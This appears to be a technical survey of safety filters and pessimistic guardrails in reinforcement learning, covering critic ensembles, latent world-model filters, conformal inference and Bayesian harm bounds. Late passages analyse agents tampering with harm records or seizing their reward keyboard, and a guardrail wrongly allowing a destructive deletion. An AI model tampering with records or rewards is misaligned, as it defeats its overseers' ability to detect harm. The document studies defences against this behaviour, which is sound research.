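Adding these inequalities cancels the intermediate estimates, so the total cost of the run is at most the first estimate, Q(x_0, u_0). Wherever an inequality fails, the total can exceed that estimate by the size of the shortfall. The bound still holds if an estimate is higher than the inequality requires. Unlike the sum for CAP, this sum follows the real run and uses the learned function, so the machine can calculate each term.

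Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to agents that adapt to a new task from a record of earlier episodes, without retraining. Their shield uses the highest of four critics' cost estimates. The main version of the shield makes actions whose estimate is above the remaining budget less likely, but does not forbid them. They prove that if the shield accepts at least one action at the start, the cost of an episode exceeds the budget by at most the sum of three kinds of error: shortfalls in the inequality, prediction errors, and the extra predicted cost of choosing an action other than the one with the lowest predicted cost.

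They then measured how often a discounted version of the inequality held in five simulated tasks:

| Task | Highest of four critics | Average of four critics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Point | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| Car | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Ant | 89.9% | 88.6% |

Even with the highest estimate, the inequality failed in 10% to 30% of steps, and in two tasks it failed more often than with the average. This can happen because taking the maximum raises both sides. Suppose two critics estimate 5 and 3 for the current step and 2 and 6 for the next one, and the current step has zero cost. The inequality holds for the averages, 4 and 4, but fails for the maxima, 5 and 6.

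Adding the shield to the agent still reduced the average cost per episode, from 1.66 to 0.87 in SafeDarkRoom and from 1.34 to 0.34 for Ant, and the return rose in both. For HalfCheetah, the cost fell by 81% and the return by 39%. But the deployed shield multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the critics' estimate. This cancels some of the pessimism that the maximum was meant to provide.

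### Why one method averages its cost estimates

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tested using the minimum, maximum and average of the cost estimates from an ensemble of critics in their algorithm, SPOWL. The minimum underestimated costs and led to dangerous violations. The maximum overestimated costs and made the learned behaviour worse, so SPOWL uses the average.

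The overestimate can become large because critics are trained partly on their own predictions. The training target for one step is its cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Suppose the maximum of several noisy estimates is on average 0.1 above the true value. The target is then too high, the critics learn the higher value, and the next maximum adds another 0.1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the error can grow to 0.99 × 0.1/0.01 = 9.9, which is 99 times the original 0.1.

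High estimates also keep the machine from collecting the data that would correct them. When Latyshev and colleagues planned with a fixed cost threshold, the early estimates were so high that the machine could hardly explore. Its performance improved only after the estimates fell below the threshold.

They also tried the maximum at a later stage, where they used the critics' estimates to penalise an unsafe policy. Overall, the maximum was safer than the average at this stage, but in two tasks it reduced the return without making the policy safer. Thomas and colleagues had also ended up averaging over their ensemble, for a similar reason.

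SPOWL accepts a plan if its predicted cost is no higher than the average for plans that the current policy proposes, rather than comparing the cost with a fixed budget. An error that raises or lowers all the estimates equally therefore doesn't change which plans it accepts. But because the standard is relative, SPOWL can accept dangerous plans when the current policy is just as dangerous.

After 5 million training steps, SPOWL's average cost per episode was between 0.3 and 5.4 in seven tasks, compared with 34 to 179 for an algorithm without safety measures. SafeDreamer, which also learns a model, had zero cost in four of the tasks but much lower returns in all seven. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate constraints early in training. At the cost rates they report, the total cost over 5 million steps is about 50,000 to 140,000. That total would be acceptable in a simulator,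 but not for a machine that has to learn in the real world.

### Whether the optimiser finds the model's errors

How the machine chooses its policy makes no difference to safety if the penalty is large enough at every state-action pair, but it does matter if the penalty is too small at a few of them. An optimiser searches for policies with a high reward and a predicted cost within the limit. A harmful policy can meet both conditions if the model underestimates its cost. Even if such errors are rare, an optimiser that searches through many policies can be likely to choose a harmful one.

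Suppose every available plan is unsafe, with a true cost of 1.2 against a limit of 1. The penalty adds 0.3 to each estimated cost, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each plan then has about a 5% chance of passing. If the machine tries 100 plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one unsafe plan passes is over 99%.

CAP's planner searches in this way. For HalfCheetah, it draws 500 plans in each of five rounds and keeps the 50 with the highest predicted reward among those it predicts will stay within the limit. If it predicts that fewer than 50 will do so, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, which also favours underestimates. The errors of similar plans are not independent, so the effect is probably weaker than in the example, but in the same direction.

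The HalfCheetah results fit this explanation. Without a penalty, the planner searched for plans within a cost limit of 152, but the robot's average cost at the end was 198. With κ = 0.1, it was 180. If overestimates and underestimates had been equally likely and the search had not favoured underestimates, the cost should have been close to the limit or below it. But the model may also have underestimated the cost of all plans, not just the chosen ones.

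The grid results are harder to interpret. The best policy usually has a cost equal to the limit, so even without any selection, a small random error would put its cost over the limit about half the time. With no penalty, about a third of the policies exceeded the limit. This fraction does not show how much the search contributed, because the best policy on some grids may have had a cost well below the limit.

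Kwon and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions from 4 to 32 in a version of their shield that removes every action above the budget. For HalfCheetah and Ant, return and cost both rose with the number of candidates. A larger sample is more likely to include an action whose cost the critics underestimate. It is also more likely to include one that truly fits the budget, so the shield less often falls back on the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. Both effects would raise the return, and the experiment does not separate them.

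SOOPER restricts the optimiser more, because Q always refers to the same cautious policy and the optimiser can choose only the states and actions from which that policy would take over. However, SOOPER trains the learning policy in simulated episodes that end when the check fails, and the learning policy then receives only a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned. It therefore learns to stay where Φ is low, including where Φ is low by mistake.

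Researchers could measure the effect directly in a simulator by comparing each trained model's penalised estimates with the true costs, first for random policies and then for the policies the optimiser selects. If the estimates are too low more often for the selected policies, the optimiser is exploiting the model's errors, and a penalty tuned on random policies would be too small.

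## Robots that predict from camera images: when models agree and are wrong

The quadrotor's state was two numbers, height and vertical speed. A robot arm that works from camera images receives tens of thousands of pixel values, and nobody can write a formula for how they change when the arm bumps into a vase. Many such robots learn a *latent world model*, which compresses the images into a shorter list of numbers and predicts how that list will change.

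In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested safety filters trained inside models that predict from camera images. One filter uses an ensemble of networks to detect when the model is unreliable. In one test, the networks agreed with each other but their predictions were wrong, and the simulated car crashed.

### A safety filter inside a latent world model

The *encoder* turns the latest images into a latent state, z. The *predictor* takes z and an action, u, and predicts the next latent state, ẑ. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the encoder for a simulated robot arm task compressed two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or about 98,000 numbers, into 1,536 numbers.

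The designers also have to define failure. They label recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier, l(z), whose output is negative if z looks like a failure. The safety value is then

V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and the maximum over u of V(ẑ)

According to the model, the robot is safe when V is high and can no longer avoid failure when V is negative. The reachability calculation is the same as for the quadrotor, but without the adversary. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns V and a fallback policy from simulated runs inside the world model, using a discount factor. At run time, the filter accepts an action if V(ẑ) is above a small threshold δ. The basic version, LatentSafe, does not account for errors in ẑ.

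Compression can discard information that matters for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in information the robot needs to choose a safe action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter must make the same decision for both.

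The predictor can also fail where it has no data. Seo and colleagues trained a model on images of a small car that never entered a forbidden area. When they simulated the car driving into that area, the model showed it jumping to a safe position elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the area is harmless.

### Three signals of a wrong prediction

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats disagreement as danger. It trains five or ten small networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent state. Each network returns a bell curve, and the disagreement score is

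entropy of the averaged curve − average entropy of the individual curves

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction removes the randomness that all the networks predict, leaving mainly the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Suppose two networks each predict one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. If they predict 5 and 8, the score is 0.59, close to the two-network maximum of 0.69. If they both predict 5, the score is 0, even if the true value is 8.

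UNISafe counts any predicted step with a score above a threshold as a failure, so V steers the robot away from these steps as well as from known failures. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction on recordings left out of the training. With their settings for the simulated tasks, there is at least a 95% probability that 95% of the scores in a new run under familiar conditions stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms but not the number of wrong predictions that go undetected.

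Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated car whose true safe set they could calculate, using training data that contained no failures. UNISafe misclassified 5% of the unsafe states as safe. A method that judged only how familiar the predicted latent state was, and not the step leading to it, misclassified 44%, because an impossible step can end in a familiar state. When they raised UNISafe's threshold by 0.3, it misclassified 56%.

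A second signal comes from the value function. Let Q(z, u) be the learned safety value of taking action u in state z. After the action, the robot sees a new image and can recompute this value as R, the smaller of l(z) and V at the new latent state (again leaving out the discount factor). The method of Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, called ACoFi, uses the score

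max(Q − R, 0)

If Q was 3 and R is 2, the score is 1. If R is 3.5, the score is 0 because the step was safer than predicted. When scores are high, ACoFi requires a higher Q before it accepts an action.

A zero score means that the pessimism condition held for that step, when the condition is written with the learned function on both sides and the sign reversed. If the score were zero for every state and action, the earlier proof would show that the learned value is a valid lower bound, provided that the classifier recognises every failure and the latent state contains everything relevant. But the score is available only for steps the robot has already taken, so the first positive score may come too late for the robot to turn away.

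ACoFi's guarantee also refers to learned values. In the long run, at most a chosen share of the steps that follow the task policy lead to a learned value below the limit. Huriot and colleagues also used learned values to measure safety. In their harder simulated task, replacing a fixed threshold with ACoFi reduced the number of steps with a low learned value from 140 to 20 per 1,000. This is evidence of greater safety only if low learned values go with real danger.

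Cao and Bansal use a third signal, the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the next image:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

This calculation uses neither ensemble disagreement nor V, so a wrong prediction can produce a large e even if all the networks agree. But e measures only distance, so surprises that make the robot safer also raise it. The encoder receives the prediction ẑ along with the image. An encoder that relies too heavily on ẑ would place z close to ẑ and hide part of the error.

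### Why disagreement can fall while the error grows

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model used in UNISafe and by Cao and Bansal. They trained it on four simulated tasks, one that involves balancing a pole on a cart and three with running, hopping or walking robots. They added a decoder that translates latent states into body positions. They then let the model predict 50 steps ahead without new images, ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

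The error grew in every case. The disagreement between five networks stayed low when the predictions started from a familiar state. From an unfamiliar state, it began high but soon fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues explain this by a pull towards familiar latent states, which makes the predicted robot drift back to familiar situations whatever the real robot would do. By contrast, when an ensemble predicted body measurements directly, its predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable and its disagreement was high.

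The latent models also systematically overestimated rewards, probably because the familiar states came from successful behaviour. Safety values learned from such predictions could be too high for the same reason, but Berger and colleagues did not measure safety. They describe their plots of the drift as qualitative and leave a formal explanation of the mechanism to future work.

UNISafe is partly protected against this drift because its value function scores a predicted run by its worst moment. One step with disagreement above the threshold marks the run as unsafe, even if later steps look normal. A slow drift in which no step exceeds the threshold would still go undetected.

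When Berger and colleagues gave the model a new image at every step, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar starts improved, which largely corrected the problem. This supports using observed error as a signal, but only for predictions one step ahead. The value function learns from much longer predictions that no image corrects.

### Taking the lowest value within a radius

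Cao and Bansal's filter does the following at each step:

1. Encode the new images to get z.
2. Measure the distance e between z and the previous prediction, and add it to a list of past errors.
3. Use the list to choose a radius q, but never more than a cap, q_max.
4. Predict the next latent state, ẑ, for the proposed action.
5. Search for the lowest V among all latent states within the radius of ẑ.
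6. Accept the action if this lowest value is above δ. Otherwise switch to the fallback policy.

If the true next latent state lies within the radius, containment and the pessimism condition both hold for this step. The search in step 5 moves downhill on V and returns to the edge of the ball whenever it steps outside. When V is a neural network, the search can stop at a local minimum, which makes the filter less pessimistic than intended.

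*Adaptive conformal inference* chooses the radius. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for data whose behaviour changes over time. The radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the past errors, so a lower α_t gives a larger radius. After each step,

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ · (α − miss)

where α is the target share of misses, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss then lowers α_t by 0.04, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring α_t to zero. The radius is then infinite according to the formula, so the cap applies.

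The cap on the radius matters because a very large ball would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. Cao and Bansal set the cap by taking a high quantile of the prediction errors in each calibration run, then a high quantile of those values. The filter starts with the radius at the cap and can reduce it as data comes in.

### The slippery car

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 runs at normal speed and then added a slippery region that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The car entered the region at step 10.

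UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed and stayed below the threshold until the car collided. A map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the slippery region. The networks had all learned from runs at normal speed, so they all predicted normal speed in familiar positions.

ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the learned value of each new state was no lower than predicted. The threshold did not adapt, and the car collided. The car also collided when it used LatentSafe, which does not adapt.

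The distance between predicted and inferred latent states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region. The radius grew, the lowest value within it fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. The comparison shows how the other two signals can fail, but not how often they do.

### A vase and a tomato

The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data consisted of 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other filters'. In one example, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while Cao and Bansal's filter intervened earlier. When they decoded the latent state with the lowest value into an image, the image showed the vase toppling.

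They then created larger errors by changing the time covered by one prediction from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, and by giving the model images that were up to four steps old. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often left the task unfinished.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions and replayed them through four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

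| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | Many with all four filters |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with UNISafe and the new filter, few with LatentSafe and ACoFi |
| Images 10 steps old | Most with the new filter, at least 50% fewer with each of the others |

The arm made 15 decisions a second, so images 10 steps old were about 0.7 seconds out of date. Cao and Bansal suspect that the old images led to wrong predictions that still resembled the data UNISafe's ensemble was trained on. In one run they examined closely, the ensemble's score stayed below the threshold while the observed error was high.

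With 20 failed throws per condition, a single rescue changes the rate by five percentage points, so small differences between filters mean little. Chance is a less likely explanation when the number of rescues halves, but Cao and Bansal chose the disturbance, and old images directly increase the error that their filter measures. Because of the extra search, their filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but this was still within the 67 milliseconds available.

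### Caution that stops the robot

In the simulated vase task, UNISafe repeatedly classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy. The fallback often failed to return the arm to a familiar state, so the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagree more often in a task with detailed images, many possible movements and contact between objects. The tomato replays could not show this problem to the same extent, because the recorded commands continued whatever the filter did.

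UNISafe's designers had found the same trade-off. In one of their simulated tasks, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. The last column of the table shows the failures divided by the number of attempts that ended in success or failure.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Failures among finished attempts |
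|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 41% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| UNISafe with a cruder score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 25% |

The cruder score does not separate the networks' lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, so it also triggers the alarm when an outcome is merely hard to predict. It led to the lowest failure rate in the table, but only because the arm finished fewer attempts. Among the attempts it finished, the arm failed more often than with the standard version of UNISafe. The failure rate alone is therefore a poor way to compare filters.

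ACoFi's tests show a similar drop in task performance. In the harder task, the car reached an average of 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with a fixed threshold, and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi, depending on the setting.

When Cao and Bansal increased the model's errors, their filter also left more tasks unfinished. They explain that the task policy had never learned to continue from the positions where the fallback leaves the arm. They also argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a broken vase, because the arm can try again. That is true for the arm, but a car that stalls on a motorway is in danger simply because it has stopped.

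Seo and colleagues' filter halts the robot and requests human help if even the fallback action has a disagreement score above the threshold. In their demonstration with the game Jenga, the robot arm kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the images differed greatly from the training data.

### What the coverage guarantee allows

Gibbs and Candès's proof counts misses. After T steps, α_t has moved from its starting value by λ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. It can't move far. Once α_t falls below zero, the radius is infinite and no further miss is possible, and once it rises above 1, every step counts as a miss. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the number of misses can therefore never differ from 20% of the steps by more than

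(0.8 + 0.05) / 0.05 = 17

There can be at most 20 + 17 = 37 misses in 100 steps, whatever the data or the errors are.

The cap weakens this result, because the radius can no longer become infinite. Cao and Bansal's theorem therefore adds the share of steps, α_traj, on which the error may exceed the cap. For the simulated arm, α_traj is 0.1, so the theorem allows misses on

0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 47%

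of 100 steps, and even this holds only with a probability of at least 95%. In very long runs, the limit falls to 30%. On the real arm, α_traj was 0.25 and the probability at least 75%, so the theorem allows misses on 62% of the steps in a run of 100 steps, which takes less than seven seconds.

The actual share may be lower, but over a long run it cannot fall much below 20%, because when misses are rarer than that, α_t rises and the radius shrinks until they become more common. CAP's tuned penalty similarly removed pessimism whenever costs stayed below the limit.

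*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this type of guarantee weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. An average suits the problem on which Gibbs and Candès tested their method, predicting the volatility of share prices over many years, because a forecaster can make up for a bad week. The coverage of their adaptive intervals stayed close to the target for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed intervals failed. An average guarantee suits a robot less well, because a single bad step may be enough to break a vase.

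A larger λ adjusts the radius faster, which helps with short runs, but it also makes the radius fluctuate more. With λ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used for share prices, the guarantee would allow 161 extra misses instead of 17, which is too weak to be useful for a run of 100 steps. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a later method with bounds on coverage over shorter periods.

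The theorem does not bound the chance of failure. Even a run with very few misses can end with the arm knocking over the vase, if those misses occur while the arm is next to it.

The cap also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. If the floor becomes slippery after calibration, this assumption fails and the error could exceed the cap at every step. The theorem therefore does not cover the situation Cao and Bansal designed the filter for. They acknowledge that the filter's own recovery movements can also break the assumption, and that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

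### One step of pessimism

SEE assumes the worst predicted outcome at every step of its calculation. Cao and Bansal's filter does so for only one step and then relies on V, which was trained on the world model's uncorrected predictions. Even if the true next state lies within the radius and has a high V, the robot may not be able to stay safe from there.

Suppose the car in front of the wall brakes from 10 m/s, and the model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² when the true deceleration is 3 m/s². The learned value is based on a stopping distance of 10 m, but the car needs 16.7 m.

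The filter makes ten decisions a second. After one step of full braking, the model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s, but the true speed is 9.7 m/s. Suppose the filter therefore allows for an error of 0.2 m/s. According to the learned value, stopping from 9.7 m/s takes 0.4 m more than from 9.5 m/s, so the filter makes the car brake about 0.4 m earlier. The car still hits the wall, at 6.1 m/s instead of the 6.3 m/s it would have reached without the pessimism.

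The allowance was exactly right for one step, but the same error occurs at every step. If the value function had included the allowance each time, it would have used the true deceleration of 3 m/s², which reduces the speed by 0.3 m/s per step instead of 0.5, and the filter would have required the full 16.7 m.

The real filter could do better than this, because its radius depends on many past errors and may be larger than the latest error. It could also do worse, because it can't measure braking errors until the car brakes, and by then the fallback is already in control. In the slippery region, by contrast, the error appeared during normal driving, so the filter had time to react.

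The classifier is another limit, because V can only be low near latent states that l(z) classifies as failures. If the recordings contain no example of a certain kind of accident, the classifier may rate both the accident and nearby states as safe, and then the lowest value within the radius is high too.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* cites a 2025 result that relates errors in the latent model to the safety of the real system. The result applies to control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. The real system stays safe if the filter keeps a margin from the unsafe set proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. To choose that margin, a designer needs a bound on the error that also holds for the robot's movements as it tries to recover.

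## Agents that act on the worst plausible hypothesis

Every method so far requires designers to define the danger, as a threshold, a penalty for each skid or a set of images labelled as failures. Designers of a general-purpose AI agent could not list every disaster it might cause. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that probably will not cause any disaster that has not happened before, even one that nobody has defined. The proof relies on a false hypothesis that the agent is unlikely to discard.

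### An agent with many hypotheses and a mentor

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of hypotheses about its surroundings. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every possible next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. Each also has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation and reward, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that observation and reward, then rescales the weights.

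Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is the discounted reward it would earn on average if the hypothesis were true, so high means good. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Rank the hypotheses by weight, and keep the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, find its lowest value under any of these hypotheses.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest. This is its pessimistic value.
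4. Follow this policy or defer to a mentor.

Suppose β is 0.95 and the three most probable hypotheses have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.08. The agent keeps all three, because the first two weights add up to only 0.9. It then chooses a policy with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 under these hypotheses over one with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, because the lowest value of the first policy is higher.

The mentor is a human or a policy known to be safe, and plays the same role as a safety filter's fallback policy. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour, according to their weights. It then calculates the value of letting the mentor act if both hypotheses were true. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

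Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

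### The theorem on unprecedented events

An event E is a set of history-action pairs. E happens when someone takes an action after the history it is paired with. For example, E could contain every pair in which the action would release a toxic gas, even if nobody can list them all.

Let μ be the true hypothesis. Let μ_E be a hypothesis that matches μ exactly until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. If w(μ_E) is the initial weight of μ_E, then with probability at least

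1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

the agent never makes E happen for the first time. Only the mentor might. The proof has four steps:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to every observation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays constant.
2. The weight of the true hypothesis is unlikely to fall far. The average of its inverse never rises, so the probability that the weight ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. Until E happens, the weight of μ_E falls only in proportion.
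3. The hypotheses that the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β. As long as μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, the agent must therefore keep it.
4. Under μ_E, any policy that causes E now is worth zero. The agent chooses a policy with a positive pessimistic value if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

The proof assumes that both μ and μ_E are on the list. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter include every hypothesis that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. They assume that the true environment is within these limits and that a program can recognise E quickly enough.

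The hypothesis that protects the agent, μ_E, is false, because rewards would not be zero forever. As under the pessimism condition, it only has to make E look at least as bad as E really is. The true hypothesis keeps the weight of μ_E from falling too far.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose that a hypothesis's initial weight halves with every extra bit in its program, and that describing E takes 20 bits. Then μ_E starts with about a millionth of the weight of μ. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true hypothesis gains weight. Even if this raises its weight to 0.5, the agent needs a β of about 0.999999995 for a 99% guarantee. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number and so provides no guarantee.

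### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a guardrail that is separate from the agent. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a limit. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each hypothesis gives it a probability.

Their first bound uses the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and harm probability. Let this hypothesis have weight w and harm probability h, and let the true one have w* and h*. Once the true hypothesis has the largest weight,

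w*·h ≥ w·h ≥ w*·h*

so h is at least h*. The true hypothesis is certain to take the lead eventually if it starts with a positive weight, no two hypotheses make identical predictions, and the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also changes the distribution of its observations, so it breaks the last condition.

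The second bound allows for this. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of it and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the hypotheses it kept. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates an action's probability of harm. The proof uses the same fact about the inverse weight as Cohen and Hutter's.

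Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated "exploding bandit". The agent chose among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm had ten known yes-or-no features. Its average reward was the number of its features that counted, and the agent had to learn which ones did. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous.

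The agent started with 1,024 hypotheses about which features count, each with an initial weight of about 0.001. A 95% guarantee therefore requires α to be below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as a simpler one that averaged the harm probability over all hypotheses.

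With a large α, the second guardrail still overestimated harm much more often overall than the theorem required, but it did so mainly for less dangerous actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

Even a guardrail that used the true harm probabilities often failed to prevent an explosion when the limit was a 10% probability of harm per action. Over 25 steps, a 10% risk at each step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

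The true answer was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when every hypothesis is false.

### When every hypothesis is false

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "realizability" for the assumption that the true environment has some initial probability. This is hard to satisfy in the real world because the world contains the agent itself, along with people and other machines, and an exact description of all that would be far too large for the agent to compute with. Cohen and Hutter point out that a list of all computable hypotheses would be large enough to make the assumption harmless, but no computer could work through it.

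Without the assumption, a form of the pessimism condition would still be enough. It requires that, for every action the agent takes, at least one hypothesis the guardrail keeps gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. But Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that predict observations well, whether or not they are cautious.

According to *Embedded Agency*, Bayes' rule does guarantee that an agent's total prediction score is never worse than that of any single hypothesis by more than a constant, which depends on the hypothesis's initial weight. Each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The guarantee doesn't cover hypotheses with zero initial weight. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes sets of hypotheses for which every Bayesian predictor keeps falling further behind, although another predictor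 does not. The score also covers all predictions, most of which may have nothing to do with harm.

Suppose a software agent looks after a company's server and considers deleting an old folder. It has two hypotheses, both false:

| | Requests that come from phones | Chance that the deletion destroys the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 30% | 90% |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 1% |
| Truth | 50% | 90% |

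Both start with a weight of 0.5. The guardrail uses α = 0.01 and rejects actions with a harm probability above 5%, so at first it blocks the deletion because of A.

Each request from a phone doubles the weight of B relative to A, because 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each non-phone request multiplies this relative weight by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so one request of each kind multiplies it by 8/7. After 70 requests, half of them from phones, B has 107 times the weight of A. A's weight is then 0.9%, so the guardrail drops A and allows the deletion, with an estimated risk of 1%.

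The agent has learned nothing about the folder, but it has discarded the only warning because the hypothesis that contained it was less accurate about phones. Giving A a larger initial weight only postpones the problem. If A started at 99%, the guardrail would still drop it after 138 requests.

An effective guardrail makes this kind of error more likely, because an agent that avoids harm doesn't observe any. The hypotheses' predictions about harm then go untested, and other evidence determines their weights.

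The weights may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a fair coin is modelled by two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The weight on each hypothesis comes close to 1 infinitely often, then falls below the weight on the other. If only one of them predicted harm, the guardrail would keep switching between blocking an action and allowing it.

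### Giving every hypothesis a cautious twin

The server agent's problem arises because its hypotheses tie the danger to the share of phones. Suppose the list contained all four combinations of the two phone shares and the two risks. The agent could not use requests to distinguish between hypotheses with the same phone share, so the 90% risk would always keep half of the weight.

Cohen and Hutter's μ_E is a twin of this kind, since it differs from μ only in what follows E. With twins, part of Cohen and Hutter's result holds even if every hypothesis is false. Suppose the list consists of 1,000 hypotheses and their twins, which start with the same weights as the originals but predict zero reward after E. Each twin has the same weight as its original until E happens. At least one pair must have a total weight of 0.001 or more, so its twin has a weight of 0.0005 or more. If β is above 0.9995,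 the agent always keeps such a twin and never causes E for the first time.

This argument covers only a finite list and one event. Each further event needs its own twins, which reduce the weight of the others. On an infinite list, the largest weight could become arbitrarily small. A program must also be able to recognise E from the history and the proposed action, which may be impossible if the harm depends on something too complex for any hypothesis on the list. The twins also make the agent avoid E even if E is harmless.

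Bengio and colleagues use a similar pair of hypotheses to deal with tampering. Under the first, the data show whether harm has occurred, and under the second, only whether someone has recorded it. While the records are accurate, both hypotheses predict the same data, so their relative weights do not change, and with a small enough α the guardrail probably keeps both. If tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, the false records will count as evidence for the second hypothesis.

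Cohen and Hutter make a related argument about an agent that could seize the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. Under one hypothesis, seizing it would earn a high reward, but under another, the reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied, so a pessimistic agent assigns the action a low value. They present the argument as informal and do not claim that it settles the matter.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

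Another remedy is to let a hypothesis make no prediction about phones. This is the idea behind *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in a series of posts that began in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For the server, one hypothesis could contain every distribution in which the deletion has at least a 90% chance of destroying the database, whatever the share of phones.

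An action's value under such a hypothesis is its lowest expected reward over the set. The agent can still give different weights to several hypotheses, so it assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

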